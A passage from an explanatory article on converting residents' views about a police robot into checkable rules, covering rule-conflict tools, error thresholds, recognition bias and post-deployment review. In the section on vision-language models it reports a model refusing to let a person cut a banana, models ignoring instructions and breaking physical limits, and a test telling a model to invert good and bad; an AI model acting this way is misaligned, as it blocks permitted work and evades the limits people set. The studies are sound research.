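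Under utilitarianism, the left room scores 1 and the right room scores 0. Under duty-based ethics, they score 0 and 3. The left room therefore gets 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the right room gets 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, so the robot saves the patient. It would have saved the patient even without the adjustment, because the left room would have scored only 0.6.

In the second example, the adjustment does change the decision. This example replaces duty-based ethics with a mixed theory that applies rules where it has them and calculates consequences where it does not. The left room again scores higher under utilitarianism, by 1 to 0, and also under the mixed theory, by 4 to 3. With the starting credences, the left room wins by 2.2 to 1.2. But the mixed theory evaluates the right room by a simple rule to save lives, which needs no difficult prediction. Under the second formula, which multiplies each credence by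 its reliability and then rescales, the mixed theory's credence for that room rises from 0.4 to about 0.87. The right room's score becomes 2.61, and the robot goes there even though the left room scores higher under both theories.

This breaks the weak Pareto principle, which requires that an option win if every theory ranks it above the alternative. Szabo and Modgil prove that both of their formulas can also break the principle, but they do not regard this as a flaw. They compare it to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found within subgroups disappears or reverses in the total. In their example, the University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a larger share of men than of women overall, although women did about as well as men, or better, in most departments. Women were more likely to apply to departments that rejected most applicants.

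The comparison explains how the reversal happens but does not show that the robot should act on the reversed result. At Berkeley, the figures for each department were arguably a better guide to whether admissions were fair than the combined figures, which suggests trusting the theories' unanimous verdict. A police force would also struggle to explain why its robot had followed someone when every moral theory it consulted opposed it. Szabo and Modgil do not claim that people adjust their credences in this way, or that machines should.

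The case for having the police robot follow a person often rests on a prediction that the person will hurt someone. That prediction is weak if the caller saw only an unidentified object, but the objection to following innocent people doesn't depend on what the object turns out to be. Participants could therefore agree, without using a formula, to give safety arguments less weight when the evidence of danger is poor.

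A matrix's columns for wellbeing, autonomy and fairness represent utilitarianism, Kant and Rawls, but its entries are not those theories' verdicts. An autonomy entry records what one group needs, whereas Kant's theory would judge the whole decision. The method also needs scores that mean the same thing across theories, so it still faces the problem of comparability. Szabo and Modgil acknowledge that a theory with very little support can dominate the average if its scores are large enough, and that numbers cannot properly represent duty-based theories.

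The credences would have to come from a separate survey, and most residents have never considered how confident they are in an ethical theory such as Kant's. The organisers could ask how much weight people give to preventing harm and to leaving innocent people alone, but the answers would be weights for two columns of the matrix that aren't based on any ethical theory.

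## How does an agreed position become a rule the robot can follow?

Suppose the participants agree that a police robot should not hound people who walk away. An officer would roughly understand what they meant. Before a robot can comply, someone has to define "walking away", decide what the robot should do instead of hounding, and set the limit.

### Policy, hardware or software

The police force can put a limit in its policy for operators, in the robot's hardware or in the robot's software. A policy can include exceptions and call for judgement, for instance by letting an operator follow someone who seems badly confused, but it depends on operators obeying it. A hardware limit, such as a speed cap or a cable, is harder to evade but allows no exceptions.

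A software rule can have exceptions if they depend on something the robot can detect or a person can enter into the system. For example, "unless the dispatcher has logged a weapon" is much easier to program than "unless it would be cruel to leave".

Dignum (2017), in *Responsible Autonomy*, similarly sorts morally difficult decisions by who or what makes them. A person can decide, the machine can decide, or the surroundings can prevent the dilemma, as on a smart highway whose infrastructure controls the cars. She also considers a machine that chooses at random when every option seems wrong, but thinks nobody would then be accountable or responsible for the choice. A random choice would therefore break the fixed condition that a named person answers for each deployment.

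A rule for a remotely driven robot can be put in policy, hardware or software, but software has a smaller role. The operator decides whether the robot follows someone, so policy is the main limit. A cable or a slow motor restricts the operator as much as it would restrict a computer. The operator's commands pass through the software on the way to the motors, so the software could block any command that would take the robot more than 20 metres from the address, or require the operator to enter a reason first. If the robot chooses its own movements, the software has to contain the whole rule, and policy governs the people who can change or override it.

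### From a value to a test

Ibo van de Poel, a Dutch philosopher of technology, describes a three-level hierarchy for turning values into a design. Values are at the top, norms are in the middle, and design requirements are at the bottom. *Designing for Human Rights in AI* (2020) defines norms as properties or capabilities that the technology should have to support the values. Designers adopt each lower level for the sake of the one above it.

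| Level | For the person who walks away |
|---|---|
| Value | Autonomy |
| Norm | The robot does not follow people who leave |
| Requirement | When a person gets more than 5 metres away, the robot stops within one second and stays within 1 metre of that spot |

Unlike "autonomy", the requirement is something a tester could check with a stopwatch and a tape measure. However, somebody chooses at each step down the hierarchy, because the steps are not logical deductions. Respect for autonomy does not entail a distance of 5 metres, and a speed cap would serve the same norm. People who agreed on the value may therefore still object to the requirement.

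A written record makes those choices easier to question. *Value-based Engineering with IEEE 7000TM* (2022), which explains an engineering standard for ethical design, describes a register that numbers every link from a value to a system requirement. The organisers could add to this register the codes they gave participants during the consultation. An engineer who wanted to change a distance from 5 metres to 50 could then look up whose position it was meant to protect.

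*Let it RAIN for Social Good* (2022) points out that testable requirements cover only technical compliance, although an AI system also includes the people and institutions around it. The robot could pass its test on every call while the operator sent an officer on foot to follow the person instead.

### The SLEEC process

Some researchers sort the norms that a robot should respect into social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural ones, or SLEEC for short. Townsend, Paterson and colleagues (2022), in *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules*, set out a process for turning them into rules. Their example is a robot that helps people get dressed at home. Users, carers, lawyers, ethicists and engineers would write its rules together in five stages:

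1. **Identify the principles.** The group can start with seven duties listed by the philosopher W. D. Ross, including justice and avoiding harm, and add others from law, professional codes and local customs. It does not rank them.
2. **Match principles to capabilities.** The group finds a practical stand-in, or proxy, for each principle. Consent can stand in for autonomy, and the robot can obtain it through voice recognition. The group then writes preliminary rules, such as "when the user tells the robot to open the curtains, it opens them".
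3. **Look for concerns.** Open curtains could expose a user who is undressed.
4. **Look for conflicts and try to resolve them.** Here the user's instruction conflicts with the user's privacy. The group decides that privacy matters more in this situation and adds an exception, which Townsend and colleagues call a defeater. Unless the user is dressed, the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why.
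5. **Label the rule and check it again.** The group records which kinds of norm the rule serves and which principles it helps or harms. It then looks for concerns that the new version creates. A user whose robot refuses to open the curtains might become highly distressed, so a second exception lets the robot open them after all.

The group repeats the later stages until further changes would add nothing useful. Townsend and colleagues accept that no list of exceptions will be complete and that some moral conflicts may have no solution. They present the process as a proof of concept. Their finished rule is open to question because a user in great distress may be the person least able to judge whether the neighbours should see them undressed.

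### Two rules for the emergency call

The same stages can turn "do not hound people who walk away" into a rule. The principle is autonomy, and the distance between the robot and the person can be its proxy. The robot can detect people, measure distances and stop, so the preliminary rule is "when a person walks away, hold position". The person may have a knife, so the group adds an exception, "unless an officer orders the robot to follow".

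That exception is easy to program, because the robot only has to receive an order. But it is much broader than the entry in the constructed matrix, which allowed following only if the caller had reported a weapon or an injury. Under the new rule, an officer could order the robot to follow someone for looking nervous. The force could forbid such orders in its policy, or the software could reject any order to follow someone unless the dispatcher has logged a weapon or an injury. The software check is harder to evade, but it would also block an officer who has just seen a gun that the caller never mentioned.

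According to the victim's entry in the matrix, the robot should stay with an injured person. This becomes another rule: "when the caller reports an injury, keep the injured person in view".

The two rules can conflict, although each seems sensible alone. Suppose a confused man with a head injury wanders away and turns a corner before any officer has given an order. One rule requires the robot to stay where it is, and the other requires it to move. This conflict arises only if the injured person is the one who leaves and something blocks the camera, so people who read the rules separately could easily miss it.

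An explicit exception resolves it:

| | Original rule | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|
| Walking away | When a person walks away, hold position, unless an officer orders following | When a person walks away, hold position, unless an officer orders following or the caller has reported that this person is injured. In the case of an injury, follow 20 metres behind |
| Injury | When the caller reports an injury, keep the injured person in view | When the caller reports an injury, keep the injured person in view until an officer or medical help arrives |

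The group then has to check the revised rules. For example, the injured man may be lucid and want to go home alone. The group could let him tell the robot to stop following him, but it would have to add this exception to both rules, or they would clash again. The order of the exceptions also matters. In the curtain rule, distress comes last, so it overrides privacy. If "unless the person tells the robot to stop" came last in the rule about walking away, an armed man could use it to cancel an officer's order. The exception should therefore apply only when the robot is following someone because they are injured.

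For the revised rule, the robot also needs a new capability to identify the person the caller meant. If its software cannot do this, an operator has to mark the injured man on the screen. Either the software or the operator could pick the wrong man.

### Tools that look for clashes

A careful reader can find a conflict between two rules, but a real robot may need dozens of them. Researchers have therefore developed a restricted, English-like language for writing SLEEC rules. Each rule has the form "when this happens, then do that", with optional time limits and exceptions. Software translates the rules into logic that a computer can check.

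Kolyakov, Marsso and colleagues (2025), in *LEGOS-SLEEC*, describe a tool that looks for five kinds of fault. The police examples here are hypothetical.

| Fault | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Vacuous conflict | Triggering the rule always leads to a violation | The robot must speak to anyone who walks away, but another rule forbids it to speak at all |
| Situational conflict | The rules clash only in some situations | The injured man turns a corner |
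| Redundancy | Removing the rule would not permit anything new | "Do not follow children" appears beside "do not follow anyone" |
| Over-restriction | The rules prevent something the robot should be able to do | The robot must keep 20 metres from everyone, so it can never stay beside a victim |
| Insufficiency | The robot can obey every rule and still do something undesirable | It holds position but tracks the person down the street with a zoom lens |

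The tool can detect the last two only if someone has listed what the robot must be able to do and what it must never do. For example, the tool will not report the zoom lens if nobody has thought of it.

Kolyakov and colleagues tried an earlier version of the tool with eight people, including an ethicist, a lawyer, a psychologist and a doctor. The group wrote 233 rules for several systems, and the checks found 40 faults. This suggests that experts who write rules together will make mistakes, though it does not show how many a careful reader would have caught. The participants also complained that irrelevant detail made the cause of a clash hard to find. In a later trial, four people resolved faults faster with a revised version that removed most of that detail. But they used the two versions on different sets of rules, and the revised version also completed some of their typing, so the trial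 cannot show how much the clearer explanations helped.

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, give an example of a conflict that such checks can find in the rules for a home-care robot. If the user falls, the robot must call for emergency support, but if the user does not agree, it must not call for several minutes. A separate rule requires a call within two minutes of a smoke alarm. If the alarm goes off soon after a user has fallen and not agreed to a call, the robot must both call and not call. Calinescu and colleagues suggest shortening the ban to one minute, which always leaves time to respond to the alarm.

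Another check on the same rules found a more alarming fault: they forbade the robot to call for help when the user was unconscious and most needed it, because an unconscious person cannot agree to anything. The revised rule forbids the call only when the user is responsive and does not agree. The robot therefore needs a way to tell whether the user is responsive, perhaps by asking "Are you okay?" and looking for a response. The police robot would need the same distinction, because an injured man who says nothing has not refused help.

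People can also change their minds while a robot is acting on their earlier instructions. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of a patient whose new consent settings allow only partial tracking. If the settings change while the system is monitoring the patient's vital signs outdoors, it must both stop, to respect consent, and continue, to meet its monitoring goal, so its controller gets stuck. The LEGOS-SLEEC tool found this conflict and helped to trace it back to the values and trade-offs people had discussed earlier. The police robot could face something similar if it was already two streets away when the caller rang back to say that nobody was hurt, and the rules would have to cover what it does next.

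The output of these tools can be hard for a non-programmer to read, since it is often just a list of events and clock ticks. *Tool for Supporting Debugging and Understanding of Normative Requirements Using LLMs* (Kleijwegt, Getir Yaman and Calinescu, 2025) uses a language model to explain each clash in plain English and suggest two solutions. Two small groups of experts in law, ethics and psychology tried to repair faulty rule sets, with 25 minutes for each task. Each group resolved all four problems with the language model and two without it. The difference is large, but there were only two groups, and both did the assisted task first, so they may have been tired by the time they did the unassisted one.

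The suggested solutions need as much scrutiny as the original rules. The tool can propose adding, combining, modifying or removing rules. If it removed the rule about injuries, the two police rules would no longer clash, and the robot would leave the injured man alone. Both that solution and the explicit exception would pass a consistency check, so the people who wrote the matrix entries should approve any change.

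The consultation may not produce a set of rules that everyone can accept and the robot can follow. In that case, Calinescu and colleagues would cancel the project, which they regard as a positive outcome. A police force should therefore keep open the option of having no robot until the rules are finished.

None of these studies tested rules for a police robot.

### A ranked list of principles

The group could rank a few principles and have the robot choose the plan with the least serious violations, instead of writing an exception for each clash. Dennis and Fisher (2024) describe in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)* how they and colleagues did this for an uncrewed aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. The worst violation was harming people, followed by harming animals, damaging the aircraft and damaging property.

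The aircraft might have a choice of an empty field, an empty public road, a field with power lines and a field with people in it. Landing in the empty field violates nothing. Landing on the road or near the power lines puts property at risk, and landing in the last field puts people at risk. The researchers tested all combinations of available sites with a model checker, software that examines every possible run of a program. They could confirm, for example, that the aircraft would land on the road only if there was no empty field.

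A ranking for the police robot might treat leaving an injured person alone as the worst violation, following someone who leaves as the second worst, and losing sight of a possible suspect as the third. If the injured man walks away, the robot follows him, because holding position would be the worse violation. If the person is unhurt, it holds position. The revised rules give the same results, and the ranking would also give an answer in some situations that nobody had foreseen.

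But a ranking like this orders violations by kind and ignores how serious each one is. Because any injury outranks a man's freedom to leave, the robot would follow him all the way home over a grazed knee. Schroeder and Palmer's doubt that people would ever agree on a ranking of the matrix's cells also applies here.

### Norms with costs

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, give each norm a weight instead of a rank. The robot may suspend a norm for a moment, but it incurs a cost equal to the norm's weight each time. It plans with a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions available in each and the probability of every outcome. The cost of a course of action is

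violation cost = Σ γᵗ × (weights of the norms suspended at step t)

Here γ is a number below 1 that makes later violations count for less. The robot looks for the plan with the lowest expected cost.

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the method on a simulated vacuum cleaner, with γ set to 0.99. They gave a weight of 1 to keeping the rooms clean, 5 to not interrupting people, 200 to avoiding damage to the robot and 40,000 to preventing injury to people. In one scenario there is broken glass on the floor, and a person has a 12.5 per cent chance of walking into it at each step. Ignoring the glass for a single step carries a penalty of 1 + 0.125 × 40,000 = 5,001. Vacuuming it up damages the robot, which carries a penalty of 200, so the robot vacuums up the glass.

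In another scenario, the robot can warn the person, who is on the phone. Interrupting the call carries an expected penalty of about 4, and leaving the glass there forever carries a penalty of 1 / (1 − 0.99) = 100. The total of 104 is less than the penalty of 200 for vacuuming, so the robot gives the warning and never cleans up the glass. If the discount factor γ were 0.995 instead of 0.99, the penalty for leaving the glass forever would rise to 200, and the robot would vacuum. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that it is debatable whether future wrongs should count for less, and few residents would realise that a number like this could change what a robot does.

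Unlike the written rules and the ranking, this method can take account of probabilities, which is an advantage when the facts are uncertain. Suppose the police robot cannot determine whether the person walking away is the one who was hurt. The group gives a weight of 10 to not following an uninjured person and 30 to keeping an injured person in view. If *p* is the probability that this person is injured, the expected penalty at each step is 10 × (1 − *p*) for following and 30 × *p* for holding position. The robot should therefore follow if *p* is above 0.25.

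But somebody has to supply the probabilities and justify the weights, and defending a weight of 30 rather than 20 is as hard here as defending a weight for a whole row was. The amount of computation also grows exponentially with the number of norms, so Kasenberg and Scheutz's version would soon become impractical.

Rules with explicit exceptions therefore seem the best choice for this robot, mainly because residents can read them and object. A short ranking could settle clashes that the rules do not cover.

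### A robot that follows someone at night

The exception for injuries has the robot follow 20 metres behind, which might frighten the person being followed. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (Zhu, Shrivastava and Johnson, 2023) describes a tired person walking home alone at night. A robot follows quietly at a constant, supposedly safe distance until there is enough space on the pavement to speed up and pass. The robot has obeyed ordinary rules of polite navigation, but the person may believe that something is stalking them and is about to attack.

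American law generally allows people to use proportionate force if they reasonably believe that physical harm is imminent, even if they turn out to be wrong. Courts also consider the person's past experiences, such as earlier abuse. Because a robot is property, even a modest threat might justify destroying it. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the person on the pavement could be justified in attacking the robot, although it was not trying to harm anyone and might not have been able to.

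They also argue that people expect different things from robots than from other people. In one experiment they cite, people trusted a robot more when it approached quickly but trusted a human more when the human approached slowly, so copying human manners is not enough. In another of their scenarios, a legged robot bumps into someone at a blind corner and sits down to show that it is harmless, but the sudden movement frightens the person even more.

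An announcement such as "I am following because you may be hurt" would help some people, but not someone who is wearing headphones, does not speak the language or is standing beside a building site. Zhu and colleagues put more hope in legible behaviour, which lets an observer see what the robot intends to do, as a car's turn signal does. They make four recommendations:

- Companies should state publicly that a person's safety always matters more than the robot's.
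- Researchers should find out which robot behaviours people interpret consistently.
- Researchers should study how attitudes differ between groups, especially marginalised ones.
- Standards should cover bystanders who have never used a robot. Most existing ones concentrate on users or on industrial and care settings.

The scenarios are thought experiments, and none involves a robot following someone on police orders. A court might judge an attack on a police robot more harshly, or it might find the person's fear more reasonable because armed officers could be on their way. Either way, the group should reconsider the 20-metre distance. A robot that stays visible, keeps its lights on and never speeds up towards the person would probably be less frightening than one that stays quietly behind. The best way to test this is to have participants walk down a street with the robot behind them, including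 after dark.

### Verification and validation

Once the rules are in the software, engineers can check whether the robot obeys them. One design for the home-care robot had it finish its current task before responding to an emergency. A tool that Calinescu and colleagues describe detected that if the user fell while the robot was fetching ingredients for a meal, the robot could miss its four-minute deadline for calling for help. The engineers would then have to change the design.

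Verification establishes that a system meets its specification, while validation establishes that the specification is what people wanted. Dennis and Fisher illustrate the difference with a robot that could step in when a person was walking towards danger. They programmed it with the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which put protecting people first, obeying orders second and protecting the robot last. They used these laws as a test case and didn't regard them as good ethics. A model checker confirmed that the robot would choose a plan that broke the third law only if every other plan broke one of the first two. Dennis and Fisher concede that they "did not validate whether the ethical preferences we chose matched" the values of the people concerned.

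Asking those people to approve the specification may not be enough. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that has to get people out during a fire at night. They programmed it with the principle of double effect, a doctrine from Catholic theology that forbids using a harm as the means to a good end. The home could switch on the lights to help people see their way out. Because lights use electricity, the designers had given "the lights are on" a value of −1, compared with +10 for everyone being safe. The negative value made switching on the lights a small harm used as the means to the evacuation, so the principle forbade it and the home did not evacuate anyone.

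Every line of that specification looked reasonable, and Dennis and Fisher think many people would have approved it. The researchers who built the system could not agree on a solution. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a side effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer counts as a means to the evacuation.

They recommend checking such systems against scenarios where people already know the right action. One test for the smart home was whether it would always evacuate people in a fire, day or night. The organisers of the police consultation could ask participants to write similar scenarios before seeing the rules. The engineers would then run each scenario and show the participants what the robot does.

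In one scenario, a neighbour walks away, and the robot stays within a metre of its position but turns its camera and zooms in on her until she reaches her front door. The robot passes its test for holding position, but the woman who asked at the public meeting for people to be free to leave might still say that it hounded the neighbour. If she does, the group needs to add a rule about the camera, and the engineers have to check that the new rule doesn't stop the robot from keeping an injured person in view.

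## Where can the robot's conduct still depart from what people asked for?

A rule limiting whom the robot films works only if the robot can recognise the people the rule protects. Suppose residents ask that the robot not record children. Even if engineers write that rule correctly and check it against every other rule, the robot will still film some children because its software misclassifies them as adults.

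### Missed children and false alarms

Imagine 1,000 encounters, 50 of them with a child. The software recognises 90 per cent of the children and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the adults as children.

| | Flagged as a child | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Adults | about 48 | about 902 | 950 |

The robot records five children against the residents' wishes. It also wrongly flags about 48 adults as children and stops recording them, so roughly half of the people it flags are adults. Adults outnumber children by 19 to 1 here, so even a small error rate among adults produces as many flags as all the children do.

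False alarms, where the software mistakes an adult for a child, can hurt people too. In the earlier recording example, four in ten people wanted video as protection against an officer who lies, and an adult mistaken for a child would lose that protection.

Detection software usually gives a probability, and engineers choose how high it must be before the robot acts. The right threshold depends on how bad each error is. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a child, *c* the cost of a false alarm and *m* the cost of a miss. If the robot stops recording, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × *c*. If it keeps recording, the expected cost is *p* × *m*. It should therefore stop when

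*p* × *m* > (1 − *p*) × *c*, which is the same as *p* > *c* / (*c* + *m*)

If people judge a miss (recording a child) nine times as bad as a false alarm (stopping the recording for an adult), the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. The robot would stop recording once the probability that the person is a child reaches 0.1, even though the person is probably an adult. The formula assumes that the probabilities are accurate, so that about one in ten people given a probability of 0.1 are children.

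If missing a child counts as nine times as bad as flagging an adult, the errors in the table total 5 × 9 + 48 = 93. A more sensitive setting might catch 49 of the 50 children but flag 114 adults, for a total of 9 + 114 = 123. Fewer than 6 per cent of the extra people it flagged would be children, which is below the threshold. People who hold to this weighting should therefore prefer the setting that misses more children, though some of them might decide on seeing this that nine was too low.

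If nobody specifies how bad each error is, the software uses its default, which is normally to pick the more probable answer. This treats both errors as equally bad and sets the threshold at 0.5. *Machine Learning Fairness in Justice Systems* (2020) observes that most justice systems take no explicit position on which error is worse. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats wrongly predicting that a defendant will miss a court date as twice as bad as wrongly predicting that they will appear, and describes this ratio as broadly consistent with stakeholders' preferences. By the formula above, a court using this ratio would predict a missed date only when the probability was above two-thirds.

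### Asking the public what errors cost

In *What Should AI See?*, Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022) asked the public how serious different recognition errors are, though for self-driving cars rather than police robots. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people gave 5,045 answers in an online survey. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to think as a passenger in the car or as someone outside it. Participants saw photographs of European streets with one object marked, such as a pedestrian, and rated how serious it would be if the car mistook that object for something else. The scale ran from 1, as bad as mistaking a car for a bus, to 1,000,000, with each step ten times the last.

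People who imagined themselves outside the car rated mistaking a human for open road at about 320,000 on average, while those who imagined themselves as passengers rated it at about 55,000. Women rated it at about 450,000 and men at about 40,000. These averages were calculated on the powers of ten, so a few extreme answers don't dominate them. The differences in the groups' overall ratings are unlikely to be due to chance.

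The researchers then put each group's costs into software that labels every part of a street photograph. They counted how many of the 817 people within the car's braking distance at 30 km/h the software overlooked.

| Costs used | People overlooked |
|---|---|
| Passengers | 77 |
| Men | 79 |
| Women | 81 |
| People outside the car | 82 |
| Software default | 90 |

The software found more people with each of the four sets of costs than with the default. But when it used all participants' costs, 85.5 per cent of the area it labelled as human really was human, down from 88.2 per cent.

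However, the groups that rated missing a pedestrian as worse got software that overlooked slightly more pedestrians. They had also rated the opposite mistake, taking something else for a human, as worse, and the decision depends only on the ratio between the two ratings. The same could happen with the police robot. A resident who rates a missed child at 900 and a false alarm at 100 gets a threshold of 0.1. Her neighbour, who rates them at 2,000 and 500, gets 0.2, so the robot would film more children under his ratings even though he rated a miss as worse.

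Participants rated the survey's difficulty at 3.04 out of 5, and some complained that they could not judge how the sliders related to one another. Chan and colleagues don't recommend using their costs in a real car, but they suggest showing participants the consequences of their answers, which is good advice for the police robot too. Organisers could show people the table of 1,000 encounters at three or four settings and ask which one they would accept. They would need to ask parents as well as people who want video as evidence, because the two groups may disagree about both costs.

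### Errors that fall on one ethnic group

The software could detect 90 per cent of children overall and still miss far more in one group than in another. If the 50 children came equally from two ethnic groups, the five misses might be one child from the first group and four from the second, or 4 per cent of the first group and 16 per cent of the second.

Two groups can also have the same overall error rate but experience different kinds of error. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) describes a system that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. It was wrong about equally often for Black and white defendants, but its mistakes more often hurt Black defendants and more often helped white ones. A test of the police robot therefore has to report misses and false alarms separately for each group. British police already publish results in roughly this form for live face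 recognition, for example in *Accuracy and equitability evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 live facial recognition*.

Another British system shows how large a gap can be. Police compare pictures of suspects with more than 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database, and could do the same with a still from a robot's video. The National Physical Laboratory tested the software for the Home Office. The journalist Quinn reports that, at one setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. At those rates, searches for 1,000 people from each group who were not in the database would produce false matches for fewer than one white person and 55 Black people.

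According to a report in the AI Incident Database, these figures came from a lower threshold. Computer Weekly reports that in the laboratory's 2023 tests of a different product, false matches increased at lower thresholds and began to affect Black people significantly more often than others. Lowering a threshold to catch more suspects can therefore make a system less fair as well as less accurate.

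Correcting the disparity with a different threshold for each group would require the robot to guess people's ethnicity and treat them differently because of it, which equality law may forbid. Engineers could instead improve the software, or lower the threshold for every child until the worst-served group reaches the agreed detection rate, though a lower threshold would cause more false alarms among adults. Where errors cast suspicion on people, as with face matching, the police should stop using the software until someone has fixed it.

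Participants may accept more errors overall in return for a smaller gap between groups' error rates. *Insufficiently Justified Disparate Impact* (2023) proposes a way to ask policy-makers about this trade-off, which organisers could adapt. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, and one version of the robot wrongly flags 2 per cent of one group and 8 per cent of the other, an average of 5 per cent. Another version wrongly flags both groups at the same rate. Organisers would ask each participant how high that equal rate would have to be before they preferred the unequal version, and record the answer in the fairness column. Someone who answers 5 per cent gives no weight to the gap, while someone who answers 7 per cent would accept two more errors per hundred people to remove it.

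### Robots that follow written instructions

Some newer robots supplement coded rules with a vision-language model, software that interprets images and text together, to decide what to do next. People can give the model limits in ordinary English. A police force could write "put people's privacy first" instead of turning that position into a formal rule, but the model may not follow the instruction.

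In *Robot Values*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) tested ten such models in household scenes. In one, water has spilled in a hallway where a woman is crouching and crying, and the robot can clean the floor or comfort her. The researchers used language models to write the scenes, the possible actions and the reactions of the people affected, and an image generator to illustrate them. After filtering, the collection had 8,707 scenes and 59,612 actions, with each action labelled by the value it prioritises.

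When the models chose freely, they tended to favour safety and fitting in with people's routines, and less often picked actions that protect privacy. The researchers then told each model which value to put first. The models picked a suitable action 65 to 80 per cent of the time when their free choice already served that value, but only 13.4 to 24.6 per cent of the time when the instruction went against their free choice. In the second case, six of the ten models did worse than random picking, which would have succeeded about 20 per cent of the time.

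Misunderstanding was only part of the problem, because even when a model correctly identified which value an action served, it followed a conflicting instruction in at most 29.3 per cent of cases. Training helped much more than instructions did. After Han and colleagues trained one small model on part of the collection, its success with conflicting instructions rose from 18.0 to 77.8 per cent on new scenes. Those scenes came from the same generator as the training scenes, though, and the model improved much less on a separate text-only test, from 48.0 to 53.5 per cent.

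These results give a police force good reason not to assume that a model will put privacy first just because it was told to. A preference for safety over privacy could also lead a robot to follow a stranger at an emergency call, because following someone is easy to present as a safety measure. But the scenes contain no emergency calls or suspects, so the percentages do not predict how often a police robot would follow someone. The results are also limited because language models supplied most of the correct-answer labels and many of the models tested were small. A specific rule such as "stay where you are when a person leaves" may also be easier for a model to follow than an instruction to favour a value.

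Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested more specific rules in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. A robot constitution is a list of rules in plain language that engineers place at the start of the model's instructions. The researchers had a model write many of the rules from pictures of things that could go wrong. To refine a rule, the model invented a case in which the rule gave a bad result, rewrote the rule to cover that case, and repeated these steps.

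Researchers compared 339 constitutions by asking a model whether a proposed action would violate the rules, then checking its answers against human judgements of whether the action was undesirable. The best constitution scored an average of 84.3 per cent across two conditions. It scored 87.7 per cent in normal use and 80.9 per cent when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good while still obeying its constitution. With no constitution, the model scored 83.6 per cent in normal use and 33.6 per cent in the reversed condition. The comparison is not quite fair, because a model without rules could not be asked about violations, so the researchers asked it the vaguer question of whether the action was undesirable.

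In normal use, the rules raised the model's agreement with people by about four percentage points at most, and it still disagreed with them about one action in eight. The much larger gain in the reversed condition suggests that detailed rules help most when something has corrupted the model's judgement. But the best constitution was nearly 300,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short book, so few residents would read it. A version with 32 rules and 12,545 characters averaged 82.3 per cent, so a police force could, without losing much, use a list short enough for people to check.

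A model can also apply a sensible rule badly. In a live demonstration, one refused to let a person cut a banana because its constitution protected fragile items. A police robot might refuse to leave a man with a plaster on his finger because its rules mention injured people. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that interpreting rules always takes some common sense, and that their constitutions are for research, not for situations that need safety guarantees.

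These models also often break physical limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) gave models written limits, such as a maximum weight for the robot to lift, and asked them to point to suitable objects in a picture. The models broke the limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of tests. Leading models also recognised risks much less reliably in video than in written descriptions, and a police robot would depend on video. Models newer than those of September 2025 may do better, but until tests show this, a limit such as "stay 20 metres back" should stay in conventional software that measures the distance and can block the model's commands.

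### What changes after the robot enters service

A robot that respects every limit on its first day may not do so a year later, even if nobody edits the rules.

The police may give the robot new tasks. A force that bought it for emergency calls might send it to watch a park, where no caller's report limits what it looks for. People's tolerance of errors can change with the setting. In *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance*, Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar (2025) surveyed a representative sample of 1,550 adults in Finland about software that screens 200 passengers for criminals and wrongly flags some of them. The number of false alarms varied from 1 to 30, and each participant said whether catching criminals or protecting innocent passengers' privacy mattered more. From the answers, the researchers estimated that people would accept about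 26 false alarms per 200 air passengers but only 22 per 200 ferry passengers, although the consequences for the passenger were the same.

Both figures are high. Finns trust their police, and only 2.1 per cent of the participants belonged to an ethnic group that faces discrimination. Wernick and colleagues suspect that people may overlook harms that fall on others. The survey also did not cover criminals whom the software misses. It still shows that a police force cannot apply an error rate accepted for one task to another without asking people again.

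New equipment or software can change a rule's effect. "Hold position" protects people less once the robot has a camera that can read a phone screen from across the street. An update to the detection software may change its probabilities, so that the robot identifies fewer children at the same threshold of 0.1. If the robot uses a vision-language model, a new version may have different default preferences. After every update, the engineers should rerun the scenarios that participants wrote.

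The people who use a system may also try to loosen its limits. British police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a face-matching system they knew was biased, because a more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects, according to Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. Britain's data regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only in late 2025 and was disappointed that nobody had told it, according to its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025). The Home Office has since bought a replacement that it describes as having "no statistically significant bias", according to Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities*, but a test too small to detect a gap could produce the same result.

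### Logs, reviews and repeated consultation

To notice such changes, a force would need records that link what the robot does to what people asked for. The scheme below is hypothetical, and participants would have to agree on its figures before the robot entered service.

| What may change | What the log records | What triggers a review |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Misses and false alarms in regular tests, by age and ethnic group | One group's miss rate is five percentage points above another's |
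| Tasks | The reason for each dispatch | The first dispatch for a purpose that participants never discussed |
| Equipment and software | The version of each camera, detector and planning model | Any replacement or update |
| Overrides | Who gave the order, the reason, and what the caller had reported | Operators override a rule on more than 1 call in 20 |
| Positions | Complaints, and participants' later answers | Three similar complaints, or 12 months since the last consultation |

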